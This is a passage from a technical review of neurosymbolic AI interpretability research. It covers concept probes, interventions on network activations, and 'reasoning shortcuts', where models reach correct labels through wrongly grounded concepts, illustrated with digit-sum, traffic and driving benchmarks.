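*A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (Wagner and Garcez, 2024) describes a way to calculate how nearly a user's logical statement holds for a trained network. Linear probes read concepts from the network's activations, and fuzzy logic combines the probes' scores with the network's own outputs. In their example, Wagner and Garcez trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and horse-like animals on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using 150 pictures of each concept and 150 without it.

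The statement "every striped, horse-like animal is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 pictures. Wagner and Garcez take this to mean that the network classes any such animal as a zebra. But the statement also counts as true for any picture that doesn't show a striped, horse-like animal. If only three pictures showed such animals and the network called none of them zebras, the other 2,997 would still satisfy the statement, and a plain average would be 0.999. The value is informative only if the set contains enough striped, horse-like animals.

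They also propose using the statement "every zebra is striped" to measure how important stripes are to the network's zebra classification. But if every zebra pictured has stripes and the probe detects them, the statement will be true even for a network that recognises zebras by the surrounding grassland.

After querying the network, a user can add a rule and train the network further to satisfy it. GoogLeNet classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. Wagner and Garcez added the rule that a striped, horse-like animal is not a zebra unless it is black and white. Five rounds of training raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94 and lowered the quagga's zebra score to 0.08.

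The combined reading for "horse-like and striped" was still 0.97, so the network did not satisfy the rule by ceasing to detect the quagga's stripes. This supports the claim that training changed the intended part of the decision, but the result is for one picture and does not establish that the network now uses colour to make the distinction.

### Concepts that are readable but not used

A concept can be readable from a network without affecting its output, so reading the concept is not enough to justify that output. Suppose one neuron in a simplified network responds to reinforced cars and another to long trains, and the final layer gives the second neuron a weight of zero. A mapping network could read "long train" perfectly from the second neuron, but the concept would have no effect on the output.

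Concepts can also be readable because they overlap with something the network uses. In the Type A network, the 20 best individual neurons for predicting "mixed train" had an average accuracy of 84%, although the concept is irrelevant to Type A. A mixed train includes a passenger car, which is relevant, so these neurons may have been responding to passenger cars instead.

These cases can be distinguished by changing the activations for a concept and checking whether the output changes. Unlike the concept scores in a concept bottleneck model, a mapping network's output does not feed into the prediction, so the test has to change activations inside the main network. For the Type B train, setting the activations for "long train" to values typical of short trains should change the answer to no. If the answer stayed yes, the justification would have cited a concept that the network did not need.

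De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite introduced a test of this kind in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023) and developed it further in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025). They looked for neurons whose activations clearly separated 200 pictures with a concept from 200 without it. To add the concept, they set each of these neurons to its median activation for pictures with the concept, and to remove it they used the median for pictures without it. They used the ontology to determine whether the output should change.

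The table gives the share of pictures for which the Type A network responded as the ontology predicted. The network has about two million neurons.

| Concept | Neurons altered | Added, output should change | Added, output should stay | Removed, output should change | Removed, output should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 92.8% | 98.8% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
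| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| War train | 11 | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The cases where the output should stay the same are an important control. If the neurons for "reinforced car" pushed the network towards Type A regardless of the other concepts, adding the concept would also change the output for a freight train without a passenger car. The output almost always stayed the same when the ontology implied it should, which is much better evidence of a faithful explanation than the success rate for justifications.

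The test also helped explain mistakes. When the main network missed a Type A train and a mapping network indicated that the main network had failed to detect a reinforced car, adding that concept corrected the answer in 96.1% of cases. For passenger cars, the figure was 98.7%. The interventions therefore confirmed the mapping networks' diagnoses in most cases.

Setting the new activations to medians produced the expected output in 98.0% of cases, compared with 89.7% for activations calculated to change the reading of an auxiliary probe. Changing a probe's reading therefore does not always change what the network uses. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had earlier also tested whether the size of the change could explain the effect. Shifting activations along a concept's direction raised confidence in the correct class by about 20%, while a comparison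 change had almost no effect.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also tested whether the network had learned that a train cannot both be empty and have a passenger car. When they added "empty train" to 1,000 pictures of trains with passenger cars, the mapping network's reading for "passenger car" changed to no in 95.6% of them. When they added "passenger car" to 1,000 pictures of empty trains, the reading for "empty train" changed in only 2%.

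De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite conclude that the network learned the relation in only one direction. The location of the neurons might also explain the difference, since changing neurons can affect only later layers, and the two mapping networks may read from different places. The network's ordinary answers were about 99% accurate, so checking them would hardly have revealed the asymmetry. A justification that uses disjointness could therefore cite a logical step that the network does not make.

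Results on photographs were more mixed. In a network that classified German traffic signs, adding or removing a black symbol or a black band had the expected effect in 91% to 100% of cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network's accuracy for Rhodesian ridgebacks (a dog breed) fell from 70% to 36% when their faces were covered. Adding the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" to 109 neurons restored it to 64%. But all the pictures that defined this concept showed the breed, so the altered neurons may also have carried information about the rest of the dog. Adding the concept to pictures of other breeds would help to separate the face from the rest of the dog, since a network that also used the body should not classify every dog as a ridgeback.

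## Consistent but wrong concepts in digit and traffic tasks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite had 1,000 labelled pictures for each concept they wanted to read from a network, but many neuro-symbolic systems have no concept labels. Their designers supply a rule that connects the concepts to the final label, train the network on final labels alone, and expect it to learn the intended meaning of each concept. This can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the final labels are right but the concepts have the wrong meanings. For example, van Krieken and colleagues' network learned to tell whether two digits differed but swapped 0s and 1s.

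### Counting the ways to get an odd sum right

Bortolotti and colleagues use a larger version of that task as their main example. The model receives pictures of two handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and must predict whether their sum is odd. A neural network, the digit reader, assigns a digit to each picture. A fixed rule then adds the two digits and outputs "odd" or "even". During training, the model receives the correct answer but not the digit labels.

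Suppose the training data include all 100 pairs of digits, the same reader handles both pictures, and it reads every picture of a given digit in the same way. The reader then amounts to a list of ten entries, one for each digit it might see. The lists that always lead to the right answer are easy to find:

1. Whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd or even, so reading a 4 as an 8 does no harm.
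2. A reader that keeps every odd digit odd and every even digit even is therefore always right.
3. A reader that turns every odd digit into an even one, and every even digit into an odd one, is also always right, because the two changes cancel. If it reads a 4 and a 7 as 1 and 2, the sum is 3 instead of 11, but both are odd.
4. A reader that keeps some digits odd or even and flips others will be wrong about any pair with one of each.

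The reader must therefore preserve every digit's parity or flip every digit's parity. Either way, it has five possible outputs for each of the ten digits, so the total is 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 readers. Only one of them reads all ten digits correctly. (This total is a direct calculation from the rule, not a figure from Bortolotti and colleagues.)

All 19,531,250 readers are consistent. Each assigns exactly one value to a picture, so none can break a disjointness axiom such as Four ⊓ Seven ⊑ ⊥. Their predicted digits also agree with the predicted answer under the parity rule. A semantic loss would be zero for every reader, and a semantic probabilistic layer would permit them all.

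Suppose the model's digit reader outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. For pictures of a 4 and a 7, the model's explanation is "odd, because 0 + 1 = 1". This explanation is faithful to the model's last step, but the pictures show neither a 0 nor a 1.

The number of solutions also depends on how the model processes the pictures. The table applies the same method to other arrangements.

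| Arrangement | Readings that always give the right answer |
|---|---|
| One network reads the two pictures together | 50¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ |
| Each picture has its own reader | 2 × 5²⁰, or about 191 trillion |
| Both pictures share one reader | 19,531,250 |
| Both share one reader, which never gives two digits the same name | 28,800 |

Marconato and colleagues point out that when a program adds two digits, a network that reads both pictures together could even use the concepts for the left digit to describe the right one. Using the same network to read each picture separately rules out most of these solutions with no downside, but far too many remain.

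A more informative label can remove the problem. If the model has to predict the sum, a pair of 3s must add up to 6, so the network has to read a 3 as 3. The same applies to every other digit, so only the correct reading of the digits fits the labels. Marconato and colleagues list four factors that decide whether shortcuts exist: the rule linking concepts to labels, the cases the training data cover, the functions the network can learn, and the loss it minimises.

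### When pedestrians and red lights both mean stop

A similar ambiguity is more serious in a self-driving car. In Marconato and colleagues' example, a car must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. The model has a concept for each and learns from correct stop-or-go decisions.

A scene can contain only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither. A model that always makes the right decision must recognise scenes with neither, because the car should go. It can confuse the other three in any way, because the car should stop in each. The model can interpret each of these three as any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 ways to assign the concepts, and only one is correct. In one wrong assignment, the red-light output fires whenever the scene contains a pedestrian or a red light, and the pedestrian output never fires.

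A car with this fault stops correctly for a pedestrian but gives "red light" as the reason. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the same concepts under a second rule, which allows the car to proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road. The car again labels the pedestrian as a red light, so it drives on towards the pedestrian. The original task would not have exposed the fault, because the car made the right decision every time.

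Formal verification can also miss this problem. An engineer might want to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, but the rule only guarantees that it stops whenever the pedestrian output fires. If that output fails to detect real pedestrians, the proof doesn't show that the car will stop for them.

### The concept map and the inference map

In both examples, people wrote the rule in advance. An ordinary concept bottleneck model learns its label predictor from data, so the step from concepts to label can also be wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues describe both kinds of model in one framework, using two maps for each.

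The concept map α takes the true concepts in a picture, g, to the concepts the model predicts. Since a real model's input is a picture rather than its true concepts, α(g) is the model's average prediction over all pictures whose true concepts are g. The inference map β takes a definite set of predicted concepts, c, to a label. For the reader that outputs only 0 and 1, α(4, 7) = (0, 1) and β(0, 1) = "odd". In an ideal model, α leaves the concepts unchanged and β is the true rule, β*.

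If nobody labels the concepts and the model learns β itself, its concepts have no names to begin with. A user has to find out afterwards which output stands for what. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any model that differs from the ideal only by a change of names. A model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here P reorders the concepts, and ψ (psi) relabels the values of each concept one-to-one. The inference map undoes both changes before applying the true rule.

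For example, suppose the digit reader outputs "3" for every 8 and "8" for every 3, but reads the other digits correctly. With the fixed parity rule, this model would make mistakes, because 3 is odd and 8 is even. A learned inference map can treat "3" as even and "8" as odd, which gives the model the intended semantics. The model is still not grounded, because two outputs have the wrong names, but a user with a few labelled pictures could find the swap and correct the names. Renaming cannot repair a reader that outputs "0" for every even digit, because it does not distinguish a 2 from a 4.

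A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of maps that fits the training data as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. The fault may lie in α, in β or in both. Bortolotti and colleagues give an example in which the training data lack every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The model learns to read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracts the second from the first:

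| Pair | Predicted concepts | Difference | Correct answer (1 = odd sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

Subtraction is right for every pair in the training data and wrong for every pair that is missing.

Learning the rule greatly increases the number of solutions. If both pictures share one reader and all pairs are present, the inference map can adapt to any reader that never gives an even digit and an odd digit the same name. By direct calculation, 833,763,690 readers meet this requirement, compared with 19,531,250 under the fixed rule. Only about one in 230 of them (10! = 3,628,800) gives each digit its own name and so can have the intended semantics.

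Bortolotti and colleagues use a program to count pairs of maps for smaller sets of digits. One set has 63 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 111,000 when the model learns it. (They say these digits run from 0 to 4, but their totals fit the digits 0 to 3, if the two pictures can also swap places.) Much of the increase comes from inference maps that differ only on concepts the reader never outputs. Treating such maps as identical reduces the 111,000 to about 127. For the largest set they tried, about 4.2 million shortcuts remain after this reduction, compared with 262,000 when the rule is given.

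### When the labels determine the concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove a positive result, an identifiability theorem. "Identifiable" means that the data determine the concepts and the rule, apart from a change of names. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each picture determines its true concepts. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 would violate this.
- The true concepts determine the label. The incomplete clothing concepts used to test CREAM violate this, because "top" does not settle whether a garment is a shirt.
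- The inference layer has a property called extremality. If two sets of concepts lead to different labels, a mixture of the two must give a less confident prediction than the more confident of the two sets does on its own.

Under these assumptions, the theorem states that every model that fits the training distribution as well as possible has the intended semantics if the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts. These are shortcuts in which α and β always give one definite output. A designer therefore only has to rule out these shortcuts, of which there are finitely many.

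Extremality rules out the remaining possibility, that a model with the best possible fit spreads its probability over several readings. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 each to "3 and 4", whose sum is odd, and "3 and 5", whose sum is even. A probabilistic version of the rule then gives "odd" a probability of 0.5, and the model could fit better by putting all its probability on the right reading. Without extremality, a label predictor might give one label a probability of 1 even from this mixture, and the argument would fail. Bortolotti and colleagues prove extremality for models that use probabilistic logic, and for most of the others they test, but not for concept bottleneck models in general.

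The task of predicting the sum of two digits meets the theorem's main condition even when the model learns the rule. If the reader gave 3s and 5s the same name, the inference map would receive the same input for two 3s as for two 5s, but would have to output 6 for the first pair and 10 for the second. Every digit therefore needs its own name.

The theorem is less reassuring in practice because training rarely gives a perfect fit. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the sum task with a small extra loss term that affects how the model spreads probability over the digits, and its concepts had an F1 score of 0.99. Without that term, the F1 score was still 0.98 for the sums but fell to 0.74 for the concepts and 0.37 for the inference map. A task without shortcuts therefore does not guarantee good concepts, even when the model predicts almost all the labels correctly.

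### Correct labels from two digit names

The main experiments compare six models trained without concept labels. DeepProbLog received the true rule, and the others had to learn it. The self-explaining network scores the importance of each concept separately for every picture, so it has no single rule. Deep Symbolic Learning stores its rule as a table of concept combinations and their labels. Bortolotti and colleagues built a probabilistic version of Deep Symbolic Learning and an ensemble that combines several digit readers with one learned rule.

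Before scoring the concepts, they matched the model's names to the true digits in the way most favourable to the model, so it isn't penalised for merely swapping names. They scored the inference map by giving it the true digits, renamed according to this matching. "Collapse" measures how many of the available names the model leaves unused.

| Model | Sum: label F1 | Sum: concept F1 | Parity: label F1 | Parity: concept F1 | Parity: collapse | Parity: inference F1 |
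|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | rule given |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Probabilistic version | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

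On the parity task, every model predicted the labels well, but none reached a concept score of 0.5. The same kinds of network had mostly identified the digits well on the sum task, so the images were not too difficult. The concept scores were low because predicting parity does not require telling a 2 from a 4.

The scores for Deep Symbolic Learning match those expected from a reader that uses only two of the ten digit names. Leaving eight names unused gives a collapse of 0.80. At best, such a reader reads one even and one odd digit correctly. Each of its two names is right a fifth of the time, so the F1 score is 0.33 for those two digits and 0 for the other eight, which averages to 0.07, as in the table. The reader uses only four of the inference map's 100 entries. Training never corrects the other 96, which explains why the map does no better than chance on true digits.

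Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simplest solution that fits. Two names are enough for the parity task, so training puts little pressure on the models to learn ten. Only the self-explaining network used nearly all the names, perhaps because its inference step is more flexible. Its concept score was still only 0.49, so low collapse does not establish that the concepts are right.

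The same pattern appeared in Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with coloured shapes. The version tested has three classes, one of which requires a large cube and a large cylinder. Three models predicted the classes with an F1 score of 0.99, but their concept scores were between 0.19 and 0.25. The two that learned their own rules scored 0.01 when given true concepts.

BDD-OIA, a driving dataset with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right), was the only one with photographs. DeepProbLog, which was given the traffic rules, reached F1 scores of 0.69 for actions and 0.44 for concepts, while the concept bottleneck model reached 0.62 and 0.43. Bortolotti and colleagues see the same trend here, but these scores are weaker evidence of shortcuts. Both models often predicted the wrong action, so their concepts may be poor simply because the task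 is hard.

### Remedies that failed

Several remedies that don't require concept labels aim to prevent a model from merging concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues tested three of them, separately and together, on a concept bottleneck model for the parity task:

- Reconstruction requires the model to redraw the picture from its predicted concepts and some additional information about handwriting style. A model that merges 2s and 4s should find this harder.
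- Entropy maximisation encourages the model to use all the available names about equally often.
- Contrastive learning encourages the model to give altered copies of the same picture similar concepts, and different pictures different ones.

None of these improved the concept scores or the inference map, even in combination. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, but a reader can use all ten names and still assign them to the wrong digits. Training the inference map on true digits and their correct labels also helped little, which is unsurprising because 19,531,250 readers fit even a perfect parity rule. Labels for the concepts improved every measure.

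A harder test used training data with no pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. The model received labels for either all the concepts or none, and its inference map was either fully trained on the true rule or not trained at all.

| Concept labels | Training on the rule | Label F1, pairs seen in training | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
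| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model with neither kind of help got almost every missing pair wrong, as it would if it had learned subtraction. Concept labels alone raised the score only to 0.40. The model could then read the digits, but training had never required it to learn the right rule for an even digit followed by an odd one.

The result for training on the rule alone is harder to explain. The parity rule treats "odd, even" and "even, odd" alike, so if the inference map had followed it exactly, a shared reader that was right on the training pairs would also have been right on the missing ones. The score of 0.01 therefore implies that the model did not apply the rule it had been trained on. One possible reason, which would resemble leakage, is that the training on the rule used definite digits, while the reader could pass on intermediate scores, which the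 inference map might handle differently.

With both kinds of help, the model solved the task, but its inference map was still imperfect. When Bortolotti and colleagues gave the map the true digits for the missing pairs, its average F1 score was 0.69, with large differences between runs. The help also included the answers to both halves of the problem, which are rarely available outside an experiment.

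### Names that can trade places

The parity rule treats many digits alike, which is why it has 28,800 solutions that keep all ten names distinct. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, where names can be exchanged and the constraints still hold.

A small traffic ontology shows how such an exchange can escape every axiom. It describes the objects that a car's camera detects:

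- Pedestrian ⊑ StopReason
- RedLight ⊑ StopReason
- Pedestrian ⊓ RedLight ⊑ ⊥

Pedestrian and RedLight are siblings, meaning they fall directly under the same concept. Swapping their names exchanges the first two axioms and leaves the meaning of the third unchanged. The ontology stays the same, so a model that labels every pedestrian a red light and vice versa satisfies it as well as a correct model does.

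The driving rules that Bortolotti and colleagues used contain a larger group of interchangeable concepts. The rules define an obstacle as a car, a person, a rider or some other obstacle, and mention these four concepts nowhere else, so their names can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways without changing any rule. Red lights and people are not fully interchangeable, because another rule makes red and green lights mutually exclusive.

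Takemura and colleagues treat the problem as a search for every way of assigning names to a network's outputs that satisfies the constraints. A task is free of shortcuts if only the correct assignment does so. For tasks with as many names as outputs, where the correct assignment uses each name once, they prove that this requires the constraints to be "discriminative", meaning that exchanging two names in a valid assignment always breaks a constraint. The constraints on the sibling concepts are not discriminative, because the siblings' names can be exchanged without breaking any of them.

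However, passing the test is not enough. Suppose a designer adds the axioms Pedestrian ⊑ Person and RedLight ⊑ Signal. Exchanging Pedestrian and RedLight now breaks an axiom, because an object called a red light would also be called a person. But if Person and Signal are exchanged too, all the axioms hold. Adding axioms about further ungrounded concepts can enlarge a symmetry without removing it. Labelled pictures of people would help, because they tie Person to something outside the ontology.

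Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three outputs and the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The constraints require the second number to follow the first and the third to follow the second, with 0 following 2. The correct assignment is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy them. The constraints are discriminative because swapping any two numbers violates them, but they still allow all three numbers to shift together. A model that learns the phases of a traffic signal only from their order could make a similar mistake.

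Some shortcuts merge concepts instead of exchanging their names. In the MNIST-Half task, the model sees digits from 0 to 4 and learns from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. One shortcut reads 2s and 4s as 3, and 3s as 2. The last two sums become 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, so both are still right. The task has only one other shortcut, and requiring a different name for each digit removes both. In the parity task, the same requirement leaves 28,800 solutions. The other 99.85% of the parity solutions merge digits, mostly because digits that the rule treats alike can share a name as well as exchange names.

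Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for wrong assignments and ran it on eight benchmark tasks. It stopped counting at 10,000. The table gives five of the results.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if outputs can share names | Shortcuts if each name is used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two binary digits differ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
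| CLE4EVR (scenes of simple objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For the object and driving tasks, the program used only two to eight invented examples of how the rules apply. More examples can only rule out assignments, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. The driving result shows that a few examples are not enough to determine what the concepts mean, but it does not show how many wrong meanings would remain after training on thousands of photographs.

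The search took less than a second for each task, although Takemura and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete. This means that a proposed second assignment is quick to check, but no known method can always quickly prove that none exists. The program also needs explicit constraints, so it does not work on a model that learns its own rule.

When the program finds a shortcut, it can rule that shortcut out by fixing the correct name of one output, then search again. Fixing one or two names was enough for the digit tasks. For BDD-OIA, the program had to fix the names of all 21 outputs, so the designer still had to identify every concept, even with the rules. On a second driving task, SDD-OIA, which also has 21 outputs, the program still found shortcuts after 100 rounds. This is puzzling, because fixing all 21 names should leave only the correct assignment.

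## Tying concepts to their meanings with labels, prototypes and harder tests

Takemura and colleagues' program could rule out reasoning shortcuts by specifying the correct names of a network's outputs. In a real model, a designer cannot make an output mean "4" just by saying so, because the network's weights determine which pictures trigger it. Labelled pictures can tie outputs to their meanings, but labels are expensive. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to use only one labelled example per concept.

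### Defining a concept by a labelled example

Their method replaces ordinary concept outputs with prototypes. A network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the picture a position in space. The prototype of a concept is the average embedding of its labelled examples or, if there is only one example, that example's embedding. The model scores a new picture by its squared distance d to each prototype:

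probability of a concept = e^(−d) / (sum of e^(−d) over all concepts in its group).

Suppose a picture has a squared distance of 1 from the labelled 4, 3 from the labelled 9, and much more from the other digits. Since e^(−1) is 0.37 and e^(−3) is 0.05, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.88 and "9" a probability of 0.12.

Training uses the few labelled pictures to improve the embeddings and a rule to learn from the rest. Andolfi and Giunchiglia apply the rule with existing methods such as DeepProbLog and the semantic loss. On a picture without concept labels, the rule pushes the embedding towards some prototypes and away from others, and concepts to which the model already assigns a higher probability have more influence. In their example, the picture shows a dog and the rule is that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. The error terms for Dog, Cat, Duck and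 Shark are about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005, whereas in a standard network all four are about 1.

However, the distance formula alone does not explain the benefit. If z is the embedding and p a prototype, the squared distance is |z|² − 2p·z + |p|². The term |z|² is the same for every concept, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves an ordinary softmax layer with weights 2p, and the rule's gradient with respect to the embedding has the same formula in both. The two differ in how the weights are set. Training can move an ordinary layer's weights for "4" anywhere the rule allows, but the prototype for "4" is always the network's embedding of the labelled 4.

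### When one example can stand for the rest

A labelled picture of a 4 helps the network recognise other 4s only if the network places them near it. Andolfi and Giunchiglia therefore assume clusterability, which means that all pictures of a concept are closest to the same prototype and different concepts have different prototypes. A prototype may still have the wrong name, but under this assumption one labelled example gives the whole cluster the right name. They prove that this example removes as many shortcuts as labelling every picture of the concept.

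Their digit task, MNIST-EvenOdd, shows how much this achieves. Despite its name, the model has to predict the sum of two digits. The training pairs contain either two even digits (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8) or two odd ones (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9). (The published list has 7 and 9 with a sum of 10, presumably a misprint for 1 and 9.) The readings that fit these sums are easy to count:

1. If the model reads 0 as t, it must read 6 as 6 − t, 4 as 4 + t, 8 as 8 − t and 2 as 2 + t.
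2. All five readings are digits from 0 to 9 only if t is between 0 and 5, which gives six possibilities.
3. The odd digits form a separate chain, also with six possibilities, so there are 36 readings in total.

One reading is correct, and the other 35 are the shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues' program found. Labelling one even digit fixes t and therefore all the even digits, and labelling one odd digit fixes the rest. Clusterability reduces the number of labels needed to one. If every digit must have its own name, only one shortcut is left, and a single labelled digit would rule it out. That shortcut adds 5 to the digits from 0 to 4 and subtracts 5 from the others, so that 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1.

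The argument depends mostly on the clusterability assumption, which training is not guaranteed to satisfy. A network violates it if it maps every even digit to 0, or if it memorises the labelled 4 and places other 4s among the 9s. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks form the right clusters.

### Results on digits, shapes and driving scenes

For the digit task, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one randomly chosen picture of each digit. Their second task, Kand-Logic, uses sets of three images, each containing three coloured shapes. The model must decide whether all three images share a pattern, such as having exactly two shapes of the same colour. The concepts are three shapes and three colours, and the researchers labelled one example of each of the nine combinations. A detector first cuts the shapes out of each image, so the prototype network doesn't have to find them.

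The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. The pretrained models learned from the same labelled examples before training on the rule. For digits and shapes, they also learned from more than 150 altered copies of each example, such as shifted or resized ones.

| Task and method | No concept labels | Pretrained on the labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
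| Digits, semantic loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, semantic loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA), DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The most striking gains, from 4% to 96% on digits and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, come from comparing a model that had concept labels with one that had none. The pretrained models are a fairer comparison. On digits, prototypes still did far better than pretraining, and their results varied much less between runs. On Kand-Logic, most of the gain came from having labels, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute to the shapes looking alike. Prototypes helped more with the final answer there, raising DeepProbLog's F1 score from 0.80 with pretraining to 0.99.

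Some older remedies worked as well as prototypes on digits, but they needed far more labels. Labelling every 4 and 9 in the training data and encouraging the model to use all its digit names gave DeepProbLog a concept score of 0.96. The same combination produced a score of only 0.31 with the semantic loss.

Concepts without any labelled example remained a problem. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none. The method places the missing prototype at random around the average of the labelled ones, so its position contains no information about what the concept means. That meaning has to be learned from the rule, which often isn't enough to determine it.

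The driving results give little reason to expect good grounding on photographs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames with all 21 concepts. The concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the standard deviation was about 0.15. Fewer concept names went unused, but the F1 score for driving actions fell from 0.61 to 0.41.

Labels are part of the difficulty because they don't always match the ordinary meaning of a concept's name. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, only one of which has the label "Person". In the other, the car had stopped for a red light, so the annotators did not count the pedestrians as the reason for stopping. A "Person" output that matched these labels perfectly would miss some people in plain view. Prototypes can tie a concept to its labelled examples, but those examples then determine what the name means.

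Prototypes improve grounding where clusters form. They add little consistency, because the softmax and the rule already provide it. The explanation "a 4, because it is closest to the labelled 4" is faithful to the comparison of distances, but not to how the network calculated the embedding.

### Obeying a rule by never predicting a 9

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (July 2026) tried to improve how training applies the rules. One of their tests exposes models that satisfy a rule trivially. A network learns handwritten digits with labels for every digit except 6. In place of the missing labels, it receives the rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6.

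The network can satisfy the rule by learning to recognise 6s or by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9. In the second case, the rule's condition is never met and the network learns nothing about 6s.

Takemura and Inoue write the rules as a matrix. Each row is a rule, and each column is a statement, such as "the first picture is a 2", or its negation. A constraint becomes a rule that derives an error, which training pushes towards zero. If a is the score for "the upside-down picture is a 9" and b the score for "the original is a 6", the error is max(0, a − b), the Łukasiewicz penalty that Flügel and colleagues tried on ChEBI. This error is zero whenever a is zero, so the formula allows the trivial solution, although Takemura and Inoue argue that their encoding forces the network to classify the digit. Only the results can show whether training avoids the trivial solution.

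| Method | 6s recognised | Upside-down 6s not called 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Semantic loss | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Matrix method | 92.3% | 77.7% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.7% | 35.0% |

Without the rule, the network classified about two thirds of the upside-down 6s as 9s. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss almost eliminated those predictions but still recognised no 6s. The matrix method learned to recognise most 6s, but it also classified far fewer upside-down 6s as 9s, so it seems to have satisfied the rule partly by learning the 6s and partly by avoiding those predictions. DeepStochLog, which combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars, learned the 6s without this side effect. When 9 was the missing digit, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of the 9s, compared with 65.6% for the matrix method.

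The test also supplied more information than the rule alone. Every picture in the unlabelled part of the training data was a 6, so somebody had to pick out the 6s beforehand, which is close to labelling them.

A second test used MNIST-Half, the task with four sums of digits from 0 to 4. Both of its shortcuts classify 0s and 1s correctly and misclassify every 2, 3 and 4. In the standard MNIST test set, 0s and 1s make up 41.2% of the digits from 0 to 4. The matrix method's accuracy was 41.1%, as expected from a model that has learned a shortcut.

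Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 removes both shortcuts, because the network must now read 2 correctly, and the other sums then determine 3 and 4. But the matrix method's accuracy rose only to 68.3%. It reached 99.5% after Takemura and Inoue also added 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. NeurASP, which trains a network using a logic solver, reached 97.4% with only 0 + 2 added.

The semantic loss reached 19.1% accuracy on the original task, exactly the share of 0s in the test set. A network that read every digit as 0 would have the same accuracy but get three of the four sums wrong. The semantic loss's failure therefore looks like poor training rather than a reasoning shortcut.

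More sums improved grounding, but each required new pairs of pictures labelled with their total. The encoding of the rules affected how well a network used this information. Takemura and Inoue tested only handwritten digits and rules without variables, and did not test whether the concepts faithfully explain a network's answers.

### Reporting several possible concepts

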